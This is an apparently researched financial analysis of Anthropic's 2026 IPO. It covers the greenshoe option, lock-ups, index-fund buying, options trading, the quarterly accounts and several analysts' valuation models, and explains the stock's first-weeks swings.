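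The pattern did appear on Thursday 3 December. By then eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, had called for faster adoption of post-quantum codes, and US agencies had confirmed that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. At 12:30 p.m. Cloudflare was up 17.1% and the security firm Palo Alto Networks 16.9%, while the crypto exchange Coinbase was down 8.5%, according to EconoTimes. Investors were plainly trading on the encryption news that day. Anthropic was up 7.1% by early afternoon, at $119.68, and it is reasonable to think the news helped, perhaps as proof of what its models can do in research. But these moves came after the announcements, so they do not show that speculation drove the larger gain on 30 November.

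A proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for federal rules on advanced AI is a less well supported explanation for the recovery. EconoTimes reported an 11.4% rise alongside the proposal but said the timing did not establish a cause. The stock did not close up 11.4% on any day, so the figure was probably taken during trading on 30 November. The proposal's expected effect on the price is also unclear, because rules that slow AI development could delay Anthropic's revenue or protect its position against rivals.

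Index funds may also have raised the price on Monday. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the stock. A minute-by-minute price record could help separate the possible causes. A jump within minutes of the papers' release would suggest that the encryption news raised the price, while a surge just before the close would suggest that the funds did.

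## Underwriters, insiders and index funds as buyers and sellers

Anthropic's stock fell on 23 November during a market rally, and index returns cannot show who was selling. The offering documents help identify the possible sellers and buyers by stating which holders were free to sell and how many shares the underwriters might need to buy. Index providers also publish the dates on which funds have to buy. In the stock's first week, these rules allowed a lot of selling but required almost no buying.

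### How the over-allotment option works

On the evening of 18 November, Anthropic's underwriters sold investors 1.127 billion shares at $83. The company and its co-founders were supplying only 980 million of these, so the banks had sold 147 million shares they did not have, a short position worth $12.2 billion at the offer price. Underwriters routinely do this. US securities-industry rules cap their option to buy extra shares at 15% of an offering, and 147 million is exactly 15% of 980 million. The day before, when the offering was still 825 million shares, Anthropic had given the banks an option on 123.75 million, which is also 15%.

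Underwriters deliberately create a short position in an IPO so that they have a reason to buy the stock if it falls. Anthropic's underwriters had 30 days to cover theirs. They could buy shares on the exchange at the market price or new ones from Anthropic at $83, and would normally choose whichever was cheaper.

| Market price | 147 million shares bought on the exchange | The same shares from Anthropic | Banks' gain from the cheaper source |
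|---|---|---|---|
| $75.61, low on 24 November | $11.1 billion | $12.2 billion | $1.09 billion |
| $81.91, close on 24 November | $12.0 billion | $12.2 billion | $160 million |
| $97.17, close on 19 November | $14.3 billion | $12.2 billion | none |

The first two gains are upper limits, because buying 147 million shares would push up the price, which is how such buying supports a falling stock.

The choice also changes how many shares the public ends up with. If the stock is weak and the banks buy on the exchange, they take 147 million shares out of circulation, Anthropic issues no extra shares, and investors are left with 980 million. If the stock is strong and the banks use the option, investors keep all 1.127 billion shares and Anthropic collects another $12.2 billion.

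Banks usually earn their fee on the option shares too, which gives them a mild preference for buying shares from the company. Anthropic seems to have removed that incentive. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans*, cites a Reuters report that the 22 underwriters earned more than half a billion dollars but nothing on the option shares. Chittum (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*, gives the two lead banks' share. Half a billion dollars on 980 million shares is about 51 cents a share, so at the same rate the option would have earned the banks about $75 million more. Without that fee, they did better buying shares on the exchange than from the company whenever the price was below $83.

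### Why the banks had nothing to buy back

The banks had used the whole option by the morning of 20 November, when Anthropic closed the sale. Dina reported that the stock was down more than 10% in premarket trading at 7:25 a.m. that day, to about $87. It had not yet traded below $83, so the banks could not have bought shares on the exchange for less.

If underwriters exercise an option for more shares than they are short, the SEC treats them as still distributing the offering, and restrictions on their trading continue. Banks therefore avoid doing this, so the full exercise of the option also suggests that they were still short at least 147 million shares and had bought back none of them.

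The banks therefore no longer had a $12.2 billion short position when the stock fell below $83 on 24 November. They had covered it four days earlier with new shares from Anthropic, so they had no need to buy shares in the market to close it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) drew this conclusion the same day. It quoted Carsten Hesse, head of index events at the bank Berenberg, who said investors were "losing an important potential source of buying support". It also noted that the banks could still buy shares for other reasons.

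It is a little odd that the banks exercised so early, because they gave up something valuable and earned no fee for doing so. A short position at $83 combined with a right to buy at $83 makes money if the stock falls and loses nothing if it rises, like a put option (a right to sell at a fixed price). Puts on a volatile stock are expensive. With the stock at $87, four weeks to run and the volatility implied by option prices on 24 November, the standard Black-Scholes formula values such a put at about $7 a share, or roughly $1 billion for 147 million shares. The true value on 20 November was probably lower, because expected volatility rose during the sell-off.

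The most likely reason is that investors were due to receive their shares on 20 November, and the banks would probably have had to borrow 147 million shares to keep the position open beyond that day. Most of the company's stock belonged to existing holders and was locked up, so there may have been few shares to borrow. The stock had also closed 17% above the offer price the evening before, so protecting against a fall below $83 seemed less urgent than it turned out to be.

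The short position would probably have given only limited support on 24 November, because underwriters do not usually buy everything back in a day. At 147 million shares, it was equal to most of a busy day's volume; on 4 December, investors traded between 170 and 190 million shares. *Stabilization Activities by Underwriters after Initial Public Offerings* (Reena Aggarwal, 2000) examined American IPOs in 1997. In more than half of them, the banks bought back shares on the market, purchasing an average of 10.75% of the offering over an average of 16.6 days.

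At that pace, Anthropic's underwriters would have bought about 9 million shares a day, roughly 5% of the volume on 4 December. They might well have bought faster on a day when the stock was 9% below the offer price. But the lack of their support better explains why the fall didn't stop at $83 than why the stock was falling. By the morning of 24 November, it had already lost $27 from its peak, and the banks' accounts had played no part in that fall.

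### Other ways to support a price

Regulation M, the SEC's set of rules against manipulating a stock during an offering, leaves underwriters three further tools.

A stabilising bid is a standing buy order that the lead bank places to stop or slow a fall in the share price. The bank can't bid above the offer price and has to notify the exchange beforehand. Other traders can see the bid, so they can sell to the bank at that price until it stops buying. Aggarwal found that underwriters had largely turned to less visible methods.

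An uncovered short position arises when the banks sell even more shares than the option would replace. They can close that part only by buying on the market, whatever the price. The position gains if the stock falls and loses if it rises, so every 10 million shares would have shown a loss of $142 million at Anthropic's first close. Banks mainly take this risk when they expect weak trading, so they are unlikely to have taken it with Anthropic, which had just priced its IPO $5 above its range. But if they did, they would have had both a duty and a good reason to buy on 24 November.

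Penalty bids affect the supply of shares for sale by giving banks a motive to place stock with patient investors or to discourage their clients from selling. When a bank's clients quickly sell their new shares back to the lead underwriter, the lead underwriter takes away the bank's commission on those shares.

Anthropic's final prospectus names Morgan Stanley as the stabilisation agent, the bank that carries out any trades to support the share price on behalf of all the underwriters. According to EconoTimes, the prospectus includes a warning that the underwriters' market purchases could support the price or slow a decline. Such warnings are standard, and they allow the banks to buy shares without obliging them to. Underwriters report penalty bids and purchases to cover a short position to the exchange's regulator, not to the public, so outsiders can only look for signs of them in the share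 price.

*Risk, Reputation, and IPO Price Support* (Katharina Lewellen, 2006) found that the prices of supported stocks tend to stick at or just below the offer price. Anthropic's stock did something similar once, on Friday 20 November, when it fell to $83.05, five cents above the offer price, and then rose. A bank's bid at $83 could have stopped the fall, but so could ordinary investors who had decided to buy if the price returned to $83, a number everyone in the market knew.

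The stock fell from $81.28 before the opening bell on Tuesday 24 November to $75.61 later that day, and probably fell further on Wednesday, to $73.85. If the underwriters were buying, they were not buying enough to hold any particular price. The recovery to within 22 cents of $83 at Wednesday's close looks a bit more like support from them, though the whole market also rebounded that afternoon.

### How many shares insiders could sell

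Before an IPO, companies usually have their existing holders sign a lock-up, which bars them from selling for a set time, often 180 days, so that years of accumulated holdings don't reach the market at once. But Anthropic's lock-up allowed existing holders to sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, equal to 28% of the shares in the IPO and worth $30.6 billion at that day's close.

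An early release of this size lets employees who have waited years sell some of their shares, and it reduces the number that can first be sold on a single later date. Employees also often need to sell when a company lists, because stock awards can bring a tax bill. Those who need to sell do so whether the market is up or down, which would fit what happened on 23 November but doesn't show that employees sold that day.

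The 315 million figure is an upper limit, and actual sales were probably much lower, because it includes all the shares that owners were allowed to sell, even if they didn't want to. GIC, a Singaporean state fund and large investor, planned to keep its stake, according to an EconoTimes headline. SEC rules also limit how much directors and other holders with influence over the company can sell in any three-month period.

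Insiders also held a minority of the shares that could be sold. Investors who had received shares at $83 could generally sell as soon as trading opened, and they held 1.127 billion shares, more than three times as many as insiders could sell. They had paid on Wednesday evening and could make a 34% profit by selling at Thursday's opening price. Buyers took about 135 million shares at around $111.50 in the first minute, and either group could have supplied all of them.

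The releases still to come add up to about 15.5 billion shares, but only about 13.37 billion shares existed after the offering. The public already held 1.127 billion of those, which leaves about 12.2 billion. At least 3.3 billion of the 15.5 billion must therefore be shares that Anthropic has promised through options, stock awards and similar arrangements but not yet issued. Many of those will reach their owners gradually, and some may never be issued. The total is still plausible as a ceiling, because adding the IPO shares and the first-day release brings it to 16.9 billion, within the fully diluted count of about 18 billion.

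Only a small part of the restricted stock can be sold soon. As many as 303 million more securities become eligible for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). At the 4 December close of about $126, they would be worth up to about $38 billion.

Research suggests that the end of a lock-up usually has a small effect on the share price. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, studied 1,948 lock-ups and found that stocks lost about 1.5% more than the market over the three days around expiry. Trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher. Investors know the date well ahead, so the price has usually adjusted by then. A typical lock-up of that period ended all at once and freed several times as many shares as the IPO had sold, while Anthropic's 15 December release is about a quarter of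 the number sold in its IPO. But holders who could have sold at $82 and waited may be more eager to sell at $126.

The later releases can't have directly caused the November fall, because nobody could sell those shares yet. Some investors may have sold other shares in anticipation. But investors had the release schedule when they bought at $83, and the stock rose by half as the first date approached, so they can't have feared the releases very much.

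### The co-founders' sales

Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sold stock in the offering on 18 November, and had decided how many shares to sell before that. On 24 November Dina reported from a filing that each had sold more than $280 million. The timing of the report made it look as if the people who knew the company best were getting out.

The seven co-founders sold 23,648,646 shares between them, which divides exactly into 3,378,378 each, worth $280.4 million at $83. The Amodeis' sales match this equal split. At $74, the midpoint of the $70 to $78 range, 3,378,378 shares are worth almost exactly $250 million. Each co-founder had apparently decided to sell that amount, and the higher offer price brought each of them another $30 million.

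The cover of Anthropic's 17 November filing lists the same number of co-founders' shares. When the offering grew from 825 million to 980 million shares the next evening, the company supplied all of the increase, so the co-founders did not sell more in response to strong demand. Their sale was not a reaction to trading either.

The co-founders' sales put no pressure on the market price. CFi.CN's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026) notes that the Amodeis sold to the underwriters at the offer price and that this was not a sudden exit by executives. The co-founders' shares made up 2.1% of the IPO. Buyers had known about the plan since 10 November, so they learned little from the filing beyond the names and amounts.

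The founders' sales look much more like personal financial planning than a judgement about the stock, because each of the seven sold the same round sum. People whose whole fortune is in one company have good reason to sell some of it at almost any price, although founders who expected $126 within three weeks might have sold less at $83. The news may have put off a few buyers on 24 November. But the stock was already below $83 in premarket trading that morning, hours before Dina's article appeared, although the filing may have been public earlier.

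### When index funds had to buy

Passive funds hold whatever their index contains, so when the index adds a company, they have to buy its shares at more or less any price. Before the IPO, Berenberg expected these funds to buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month, and the index analytics firm Intropic estimated that they would buy 29% of the shares sold, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). The two estimates roughly agree, since $19 billion would have bought about 257 million shares at the middle of the price range, and 29% of the 825 million shares then on offer is 239 million.

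A week later Dina gave Intropic's estimate as up to 30%. Thirty percent of the full 1.127 billion shares is about 338 million. Index funds could therefore be expected to buy between 240 and 340 million shares, close to the 315 million that insiders could sell from the first day.

The two did not arrive together. Insiders could sell from 19 November, whereas the large funds had to buy on a few fixed dates, the first of them eleven days later:

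| Date | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Insiders may sell | up to 315 million shares |
| 30 November, close | MSCI adds the stock to its global standard indexes | – |
| 11 December, close | Expected entry to the Russell 1000 | – |
| 15 December | Next lock-up release | up to 303 million securities |
| 21 December, before the open | Entry to the Nasdaq-100 | about $6 billion, or 50 million shares |

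SpaceX joined the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, about a week after it listed in June. FTSE Russell, which runs that index, and Nasdaq had both changed their rules in 2026 to admit big new companies faster, but Anthropic listed so close to their regular December reviews that they could wait for those. Hesse told Bloomberg on 17 November that the later dates would make for a "slightly less squeezy" share price, and that traders who buy ahead of index funds might hold off longer.

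The limited buying by index funds is one of the better explanations for the weakness of the first week. For six sessions, a record quantity of new stock had to be sold mostly to investors who chose to buy it at the going price. This explains the lack of demand better than it explains the timing of the fall, though. Traders already knew the schedule on 17 November, and one who expected forced buying on the 30th could have bought at $82 on the 24th and waited three trading days.

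The MSCI purchases probably contributed to the 15.9% jump on 30 November. CFi.CN lists them first among several reasons, including broker recommendations and Amodei's policy proposal, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. But index funds do most of their buying at or near the close, because they want to pay the price at which the index adds the stock. If the 11.4% gain that EconoTimes reported alongside Amodei's proposal came from that session, as seems likely, most of the rise happened earlier in the day. Traders buying ahead of the funds could account for some of that earlier rise.

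A price that rises only because funds are forced to buy should fall back once they have finished. Anthropic's stock slipped in premarket trading on 1 December, but closed that day up 4% and kept climbing. Its 15.9% jump was also unusually large. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon's *The Disappearing Index Effect* found that the average gain for a company joining the S&P 500 had shrunk from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the decade to 2020. Most of those companies had traded for years. A newly listed stock with few tradable shares might react more strongly, but it would have to react many times more strongly to explain Anthropic's gain.

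Nasdaq confirmed Anthropic's place in the Nasdaq-100 on the evening of 3 December, sooner than expected, MarketWatch reported in *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). Nasdaq will announce the other changes from its annual review on 11 December. New companies used to wait months to join the index but now need only 15 trading days.

Index funds' purchases should be modest. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites market estimates of $6 billion, including $4.5 billion from one fund, Invesco QQQ. At the 3 December closing price, $6 billion would buy about 50 million shares, less than a third of the number traded on 4 December.

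The $6 billion is surprisingly little for a company whose market value MarketWatch put just below Meta's. Products tracking the index hold more than $800 billion, so it implies a weight of about 0.75%. Presumably the index counts only part of Anthropic's stock because holders can trade so little of it. If so, later lock-up releases would raise the weight, and index funds would have to buy some of the shares that insiders become free to sell.

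Joining an index also does not guarantee that a stock will rise that day. SpaceX fell almost 7% when it entered the Nasdaq-100 in July, according to RYT9's *หุ้น Anthropic จ่อเข้า Nasdaq 100 วันที่ 21 ธ.ค. นี้* (2026).

### Options trading on 24 November

Options let investors bet on a stock without owning it. A call gives its holder the right to buy at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put gives the right to sell at one. Each contract normally covers 100 shares. By noon on 24 November, investors had traded almost 500,000 Anthropic contracts for about $250 million, which made Anthropic the sixth most active stock in the options market, according to CNBC figures cited by Inquisitr.

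Nearly 300,000 of the contracts were puts and about 200,000 were calls. That looks like a market betting on further falls, but a put has a seller as well as a buyer, and the seller wants the stock to rise. The largest trades pointed in both directions:

| Trade | Pays off at expiry if the stock is | Position at about $126 on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of almost 11,000 puts at $75, for $7.5 million, expiring mid-December | below $68.15 | far from paying off |
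| Purchase of 3,000 calls at $85, for $2.2 million, expiring 15 January | above about $92 | worth at least $12 million |
| Sales of puts at $120, for $40 a share, expiring 18 December | above $80 | maximum profit if the stock stays above $120 |

Almost a dozen of the $120 put sales came within moments of each other, so one trader probably made them all. The seller of such a put gains and loses about as much as someone who bought the stock at $80, but gains nothing more once the price passes $120. With the shares in the high $70s or low $80s, these sales were a large, confident bet on a recovery, though a quick reader would count them as pessimism because they add to put volume.

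Options traders also expected large moves in Anthropic's shares. Implied volatility, the yearly variation that would justify the prices they were paying, rose to 96%. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives about 6% a day. A 6.5% fall would be extraordinary for most large companies, but it was close to the daily move these traders expected from Anthropic. The comparison is somewhat circular, because they had raised their estimate during the sell-off itself.

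Options trading may have deepened the midday low, but it did not start the fall, because the stock had already dropped below $83 before the opening bell, when there is little or no options trading. A dealer who sells a put loses money when the stock falls, and hedges by selling shares, then more of them as the price drops. The 500,000 contracts covered 50 million shares, and a dealer typically hedges around half of that for an option with a strike near the market price. Even if every trade had led dealers to sell, they would have sold about 25 million shares, and the $120 puts alone show that the trades partly offset each other.

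### Short sellers and the limits of the filings

Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. Their sales add to supply, as insiders' sales do. *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*, an Investing.com report, describes short positions growing ahead of the 15 December lockup release. It presumably relies on private estimates from stock-lending data. US brokers report short positions twice a month, and the first official count that can include Anthropic covers the end of November and comes out in the second week of December.

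That count will do little to explain 24 November, because it will miss a short seller who sold on the 23rd and bought back on the 25th. If short positions did grow into December, that is slight evidence against a popular explanation for rebounds like Anthropic's, that short sellers drive up the price by rushing to buy back the shares they borrowed. Such a rush should reduce the number of borrowed shares.

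For every other group too, the prospectus shows exactly how many shares could be sold, but records of who sold are mostly private. Directors, senior executives and holders of more than 10% of a class of stock have two business days to report a trade, so any large sale by Anthropic's leadership on 24 November should have been public by the end of that week. An engineer who sold $1 million of stock that day would not have had to file anything. The underwriters know which clients received shares at $83, and Nasdaq and its regulators can trace individual orders, but none of them publishes the names.

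A few investors disclose more than they must. ARK Invest, the fund company run by Cathie Wood, had bought $90.8 million of the stock by the morning of 20 November, Dina reported. At the first day's closing price, that would buy about 930,000 shares, or 0.08% of the IPO. On the selling side, the analyst Dan Ives suggested in Inquisitr's report that Anthropic was having a rough time because investors were taking on risk in other stocks. This fits Monday's rally, which Anthropic missed, but it is one analyst's interpretation of public prices.

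In mid-February, large institutions will report the shares they held on 31 December. The reports will show which funds still own Anthropic and roughly how much, so a fund that took a big allotment and held it will be easy to spot. They won't show Anthropic shares that a fund bought at $83 on 18 November and sold on the 24th.

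## The company's accounts and what analysts thought the shares were worth

When the stock fell on Tuesday 24 November, Anthropic's latest accounts were the third-quarter results it had added to the prospectus on 2 November. Everyone who paid $83 could have read them first, so they can't explain why the stock fell that day, but they do help in judging whether $83 was a reasonable price. Research firms and brokers published estimates ranging from about $8 to $150 a share.

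### Revenue and running costs

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in the third quarter alone was higher, at $16.95 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Most of the quarterly figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A dagger marks a number calculated from the half-year totals.

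| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion† | – | −$1.67 billion† | −13% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | +$0.97 billion | 19% |
| July to September | $16.95 billion | 47% | −$0.57 billion | 15% |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business, before interest, tax and gains or losses on financial items. The adjusted margin also leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts.

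Anthropic added almost $7 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and a little over $5 billion in the third. A fast-growing company's percentage growth nearly always falls as it gets bigger, but Anthropic's growth also fell in dollars. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, the finance professor Damodaran (2026) attributes the slowdown to OpenAI's gains in market share, a shortage of computing capacity, and customers who moved to cheaper open-source models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Claude was weaker relative to its rivals for a period, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

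It matters which of these caused most of the slowdown, because Anthropic can fix a computing shortage by buying more capacity but can't end a price war that way. The only evidence in the accounts is that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 51% instead of 47%. Lower prices were therefore a small part of the slowdown, though the $600 million doesn't include revenue lost from customers who left altogether.

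Computing is Anthropic's largest cost. It took 58% of third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). Anthropic blamed the quarter's operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals, and on a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

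Whether the company was profitable depends on the measure. Mowshowitz calls it profitable, citing the $3.9 billion in cash its operations generated in the first half. But it had an operating profit in only one of its last seven quarters.

Much of the revenue also depends on a few other companies. Five customers supplied about 25% of it in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly half came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with Anthropic for users. The company also estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found had broken its usage rules. The customer base is widening quickly, though. Anthropic counts more than 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 over the past year, over 12 times as many as a year earlier.

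### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes. The charge grew because the company had become more valuable.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and may exchange the loan for ten shares, worth $10 each at the time. A year later the shares are worth $50 each. The investor can now get $500 of stock, so the note is worth at least $500. If the company carries the note in its accounts at current value, as Anthropic did, its debt rises from $100 to $500 and it records a $400 loss, though no cash leaves the company. When the investor takes the shares, the $500 moves from debt to shareholders' equity.

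The note holders gain at the expense of the other shareholders, who in the example give up $500 of stock for a $100 loan. But the fully diluted share count already includes the shares that the notes turn into, so an investor who values Anthropic on that count and also subtracts $72 billion is counting the same expense twice. Mowshowitz similarly describes the notes as effectively converted already.

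The net loss minus the note charge is about $8.3 billion, which Damodaran calls an operating loss. The operating loss in the filing was $693 million. The other $7.6 billion or so arose outside operations, so the smaller figure is the better measure of how much the business itself was losing.

The net loss was $23.3 billion in the third quarter, again mostly because of the notes, and $104 billion over the first nine months. If any notes are still outstanding on 31 December, the stock's rise from $83 to about $126 will increase their value, and Anthropic's first annual results as a public company could therefore show another very large loss.

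### Commitments of $900 billion

By 30 September, Anthropic had agreed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Later agreements brought the total in the 10 November prospectus to $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion* (Phalippou, 2026). These are commitments to future spending, not existing debt. Of the September total, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion (including that $69.8 billion) by the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045.

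吕 notes that about $213.8 billion of the total carries termination rights or conditions, such as a partner finding financing, finishing a facility or getting regulators' approval. The remaining roughly $680 billion has neither.

According to CNBC's account of SpaceX's prospectus, relayed by anintent.pages.dev, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for computing at a data centre in Memphis. That comes to about $45 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 but only 5% of its total commitments.

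Anthropic's computing commitments for the first year, $69.8 billion, are slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. Computing took 57% of revenue in the first nine months, and to keep to that proportion Anthropic would need revenue of about $122 billion in the year to September 2027. *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, Anthropic's own lead underwriter, forecasts $136 billion for calendar 2027. The commitments roughly fit that forecast, but if revenue grew much more slowly, computing would take more than 57% of it.

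Anthropic has time to adjust. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sales added about $117 billion. Together, these sums would cover nearly 60% of the payments due by the end of 2030, without counting any revenue. A slow year would probably hurt the stock long before it threatened the company's ability to pay. Lenders still face some risk. Damodaran cites a credit rating of BB+, one step below investment grade.

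### What $83 assumes about 2031

At $82.78 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, or roughly 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, as Dina reported on 24 November. The multiple was about 22 when based on third-quarter revenue times four, because sales had grown so fast.

Another way to judge the price is to work out what the company would have to earn later to justify it:

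price today = (2031 revenue × net profit margin × earnings multiple) ÷ ((1 + discount rate)⁵ × number of shares)

The earnings multiple is what investors in 2031 would pay for each dollar of yearly profit. The discount rate is the yearly return a buyer wants for waiting five years and taking the risk. Phalippou uses a multiple of 25 and a net margin of 20% as illustrations, and on those figures a $1.5 trillion company needs about $60 billion of profit and $300 billion of revenue. He doesn't account for the five-year wait, though. A buyer who wants 10% a year needs the company to be worth 61% more by the end of it, which raises the necessary revenue to about $485 billion.

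| Discount rate | Revenue needed in 2031 at a 20% net margin | At 25% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $442 billion | $354 billion | $295 billion |
| 10% | $485 billion | $388 billion | $323 billion |
| 12% | $531 billion | $425 billion | $354 billion |

These figures are based on 18.14 billion shares and no further stock awards, which is generous to the company. They exclude its cash, on the assumption that the commitments will use it up. If the company kept the cash, it would add about $14 a share.

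For revenue to reach $485 billion from Goldman's $136 billion in 2027, it has to grow by about 37% a year for four years. Anthropic has grown far faster than that so far, but from a much smaller base. Keeping the 10% discount rate and the 20% margin and changing only the growth rate gives:

| Yearly growth, 2027 to 2031 | Revenue in 2031 | Value per share today |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $332 billion | $57 |
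| 30% | $388 billion | $66 |
| 35% | $452 billion | $77 |
| 40% | $522 billion | $89 |
| 45% | $601 billion | $103 |
| 50% | $689 billion | $118 |

On 24 November the stock fell $5.70, from about $87.60 to $81.91. In this calculation, a cut in investors' growth forecast from 39.3% to 37.0% a year would account for the whole fall. A cut from 40% to 35% would lower the price by $12. Nobody can forecast a young company's growth in 2030 to within two percentage points, so a valuation model can't show whether Monday's price or Tuesday's was closer to what the shares were worth.

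Even next year's revenue is very uncertain. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continues, and $193 billion at the slowest of the eight growth rates it measures in the filing. Replacing Goldman's $136 billion with those figures in the calculation, and assuming 37% growth afterwards, gives $50 and $118 a share. Nearly every price the stock has traded at is between those two values.

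Cape Fear Advisors calculated that a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year over ten years in the slow case, less than the roughly 5% on a US government bond, and 11.4% to 13.9% in the fast case. At $83 a share, the valuation was a quarter lower, which adds about 3 percentage points a year, so even the slow case would have matched or beaten the bond. At $126, the company is worth about $2.3 trillion, so the returns compare less favorably with the bond than the published figures do.

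### Three professional models

Damodaran published a much more detailed valuation on 28 October. According to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), he expected revenue of about $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5% and a cost of capital (his discount rate) of 9.74%. He also assumed that each $1 of investment would add $3 of yearly revenue. These assumptions gave a value of $1.48 trillion, or about $82 a share on the fully diluted count.

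The stock closed at $81.91 four weeks later, within a dollar of Damodaran's estimate. The close match was luck, because his range for 2036 revenue ran from $200 billion to $1.5 trillion. He compared reading the prospectus to looking at a kindergarten child's report card and deciding how much to save for college.

Before the public filing, an analysis by the research firm PitchBook (2026) focused on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. PitchBook calculated that a value of $965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. It estimated the second-quarter margin at about 44% and calculated that the fair value would fall by 70% to 81% if the margin dropped below 35%.

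PitchBook later estimated that Anthropic was worth $1.42 trillion, or $1.27 trillion if spending on AI resources passed $600 billion before 2031 and revenue failed to keep up. MarketWatch noted that Anthropic had disclosed about $450 billion in commitments for that period, which was below the $600 billion threshold.

New Constructs, which sells stock research to investors, reached by far the lowest estimate of the three. *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) describes its three cases. To be worth $2 trillion, Anthropic would need revenue of $3.6 trillion in 2035, more than the combined current sales of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle. The required revenue is so high because New Constructs assumes an after-tax margin of only 10% for a decade. Doubling the margin would halve the revenue needed for the same profit. A middle case, with growth of 36% a year from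 2028, gives a value of $1.1 trillion, or a little over $60 a share.

New Constructs' lowest valuation, $144 billion or about $8 a share, is hard to accept. It assumes that Anthropic earns $89 billion after tax in 2035, as much as Meta earned over the past year. With the multiple of 25 and the 10% discount rate used above, that profit implies about $52 a share. New Constructs must be deducting a great deal for investment before 2035, or expecting almost no growth after it.

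The firm's argument about competition is stronger than its estimate. It thinks open-source models will keep Anthropic from charging enough to make a profit, and Phalippou has the same doubt. He notes that in March 2026 only 22 points separated the four leading developers on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, from Anthropic at 1,503 to OpenAI at 1,481. He grants that switching would be costly for a company that has built Claude into its software, but sees no reason why that should protect high margins for decades. He also asks, without answering, how much of the money from AI will go to chip makers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers instead of the developers.

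Phalippou objects more broadly that precise arithmetic makes these models seem more reliable than they are, because nobody has the evidence to attach probabilities to the inputs. He is right about the probabilities, but the models are still useful for finding inconsistent beliefs. For example, an investor who expects 25% growth after 2027 and a 20% margin, and wants a 10% annual return, should not pay $83 a share.

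### The private price in May

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). When the stock touched $75.61 on 24 November, headlines valued the company at just under $1 trillion, which understated its gain over the previous six months. The headlines used the basic share count, whereas valuations in private rounds normally use the larger, fully diluted count.

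The IPO price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.51 trillion on a fully diluted basis. About $105 billion of that was new money from the IPO and the private placement, excluding the underwriters' option. Without that money, the valuation was $1.40 trillion, 45% more than in May.

The gain per share may have been smaller. The exact price the private investors paid in May isn't public, but it was about $57 a share if Anthropic had as many fully diluted shares then as it did just before the offering, about 16.9 billion. Anthropic was hiring quickly and had probably promised more stock in between, in which case they paid more than $57.

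Private investors who bought at the May price of $57 were still 32% ahead at $75.61 and about 29% ahead at the lowest reported trade, $73.85. The November fall therefore erased part of the gain since May, but the shares probably never came near the May price. By late October, trading in private shares had valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion, 金融界 reports, and 吕 writes that investors' expectations for the IPO valuation had fallen from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The $83 offer price was in line with that lower expectation.

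### The buy ratings

Almost every analyst who published on the stock recommended it. Melius Research, Citizens and New Street Research's Pierre Ferragu all issued buy ratings before the listing, according to Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic’s Stock Receives Buy Rating Ahead Of IPO*. Two days before trading began, the highest price target was $105, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic尚未上市便获“买入”评级 机构目标价最高达105美元* (2026). Investors who bought at the $111.50 open therefore paid more than the highest target, and such targets are usually forecasts of the price 12 months ahead.

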